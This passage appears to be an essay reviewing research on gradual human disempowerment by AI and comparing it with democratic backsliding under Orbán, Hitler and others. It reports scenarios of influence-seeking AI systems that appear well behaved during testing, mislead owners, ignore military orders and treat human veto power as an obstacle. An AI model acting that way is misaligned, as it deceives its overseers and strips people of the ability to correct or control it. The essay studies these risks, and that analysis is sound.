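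Suppose workers' taxes provide 80 percent of a government's revenue, and a general strike stops half of those payments. The government loses 40 percent of its revenue during the strike, so it has a strong reason to negotiate. If automation reduces workers' share of revenue to 20 percent, the same strike costs the government only 10 percent, and workers lose most of their bargaining power even though their legal right to strike has not changed.

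Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live mainly on income from resources such as oil and so have less need to bargain with taxpayers. The comparison shows only that a rich government can neglect its people. Norway has a great deal of oil and has remained a democracy, probably because its institutions were already strong when it found the oil.

They also argue that losses in one area make losses in others more likely. Companies that profit from AI can pay for lobbying, and AI-made news and entertainment can make further automation seem normal. Politicians may keep the formal power to decide while AI systems advise them on which laws to pass, draft the text and interpret it afterwards.

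In *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026), Subramanyam Sahoo describes how the process could become irreversible. Institutions come to see human deliberation as slow and expensive, so they delegate more of it to AI. People then lose the skills they would need to challenge the results, which makes further delegation look more sensible. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for disempowerment in people's everyday use of chatbots. It distinguishes this from the more permanent, structural kind that Kulveit and colleagues describe, but suggests the two could be linked, because teams of people and AI might outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflects the values of the people in them.

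### Systems that seek influence, and societies that break

Christiano described a related process in the first part of *What failure looks like* (2019). AI becomes very good at improving whatever people can measure. For example, police forces reduce the number of reported crimes without preventing crime. The measures become worse indicators of what people care about, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

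In the second part, some AI systems seek influence. Developers train models by keeping the versions that perform well. A system that seeks influence will also perform well, because that gets people to rely on it. Testing for good behaviour may not remove such systems, since appearing well behaved also helps them gain influence. At first they would offer useful services and sensible advice. Christiano thinks a sudden breakdown could follow during a war or natural disaster, with many automated systems failing at once and people unable to recover.

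Christiano also describes a quieter ending in which military leaders give an order and their automated forces ignore it. He writes that such "bloodless revolutions" are possible if influence-seeking systems operate legally or through deception. This account is closer than *Gradual Disempowerment* to the history of elected leaders who became autocrats, because the systems have an aim and behave well until they no longer need to. But Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems.

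*The Veto Variable* (2026) connects the two accounts. It treats people's power to overrule an AI system as a hindrance to the system whatever its goal, and argues that even a correctly specified goal of human welfare gives little reason to preserve that power. If this is right, a system whose goal really was to prevent blackouts might still treat public consultation mainly as a source of delay.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) contrasts "decisive" risks, in which one abrupt event destroys humanity or its prospects, with "accumulative" ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event triggers a collapse from which it cannot recover. She illustrates the accumulative case with a scenario set in 2040, in which each problem makes the others harder to fix. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before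 2025, fabricated news has made public debate almost impossible, and criminals use networks of hijacked household devices to attack power grids.

Nobody gains control in this scenario, so it supports only part of the analogy with elected leaders. It resembles Germany between 1930 and 1933 more than Hungary after 2010. Years of rule by emergency decree had weakened the German parliament before the Reichstag fire gave Hitler a pretext to seize more power. The fire would probably have done far less political damage if parliament had been healthy.

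### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the report on AI-enabled coups, accepts much of the mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment* but doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), he points out that people would still own the companies and data centres. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners, and if they earn wages, governments can tax them. He also finds it hard to see how a few dozen political and business leaders, warned by honest AI advisers, would compete so fiercely that they all lost control.

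Davidson therefore expects that if AI systems serve their users faithfully, power will probably become extremely concentrated in the hands of a few people. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either that outcome or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, though he acknowledges that these are rough guesses. Whether a few people keep power or no one does may matter little to most citizens, because they would lose their influence either way.

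His argument about ownership is strong as long as owners can direct what they own, but Christiano's essay suggests that investors might legally own very profitable companies while AI advisers mislead them about what their money is achieving. Davidson would count this as misalignment, so the disagreement is partly about what that word means. AI that faithfully serves a company or ministry helps the public only as far as that institution does, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that as institutions need people less, they will serve them less.

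Davidson also argues that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be good, since people are often selfish and incompetent. Davidson adds that a slow process would leave time to respond, with help from powerful AI. This second point is less reassuring because executive aggrandizement is also slow. Opponents in Venezuela and Turkey had years to respond but spent many of them disagreeing about how serious the danger was.

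The sociological objection is that people would fight back. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh for treating society as a passive audience. He argues that they describe only feedback loops that make matters worse, although new technology has often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811–12, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly to win rules on the use of AI. He also expects countries to diverge. For example, the European Union's labour protections may reduce the impact of job losses, while China's government can control both how companies deploy AI and what people hear about it.

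Jedlička is probably right that a smooth, worldwide slide is unlikely, but his examples are weaker evidence that resistance would succeed. He concedes that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived, whereas the writers could bargain because studios still needed them. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI-equipped security forces to contain a revolt. Jedlička also supports their case when he explains that "lock-in" from sunk costs and routines can make an early choice hard to reverse even when a better one exists.

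A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions Kulveit and colleagues' assumption that institutions currently serve people well enough for citizens to notice and correct problems. If this assumption is too generous, people have less influence to lose than the theory implies, but they are also less able to defend the influence they have.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes losing influence from losing it permanently. People could be numerous and prosperous and still have no meaningful say over the direction of civilisation. That loss is permanent only if they also have no realistic way to reverse it. Dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to either kind of loss. Hospitals depend on electricity, but electricity companies do not decide whom hospitals treat. Bales makes a related distinction in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*,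 asking what would have to be true for people to lose power when AI systems gain it.

### How far does the analogy with elected leaders go?

As a warning, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, points out that Hitler and Putin first gained power through democratic processes and then removed checks and balances incrementally. The cases support part of this. Parliaments and voters have repeatedly approved measures that weakened their own power, and they could tell little about where the steps were leading from the fact that each was legal. People could make the same mistake with AI, especially because most steps would have better justifications than Orbán's did. But Hitler relied on violence and moved quickly, so he is a poor example of someone gaining control gradually and lawfully.

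The same history also gives reasons for optimism. Orbán still lost an election and left office, and the leaders whom voters could no longer remove relied on force. By this reasoning, AI systems with only lawful influence would have partial power that people could contest and take back. The reasoning is sound while people still do most of the state's work, but it weakens as AI takes over that work. *AI-enabled coups* warns that a leader with exclusive access to advanced AI could also exploit this change.

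Others may think the analogy too weak to support either conclusion. Orbán and Erdoğan were people with known ambitions who held office and led a party. An AI system is a product that a company can retrain or withdraw, and *Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario with no equivalent of the leader. The share of backsliding democracies that became autocracies is therefore not an estimate of the probability that AI systems will take control. No country has yet handed most of its government to AI, so there is no direct record to consult.

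This last objection is the most convincing about probabilities, but the historical cases still show which questions to ask about a particular handover, such as who could reverse it and whether those people would still have the means. Some of the answers can be tested now. For example, a tax authority could switch off its AI for a week and see whether its staff can still collect taxes.
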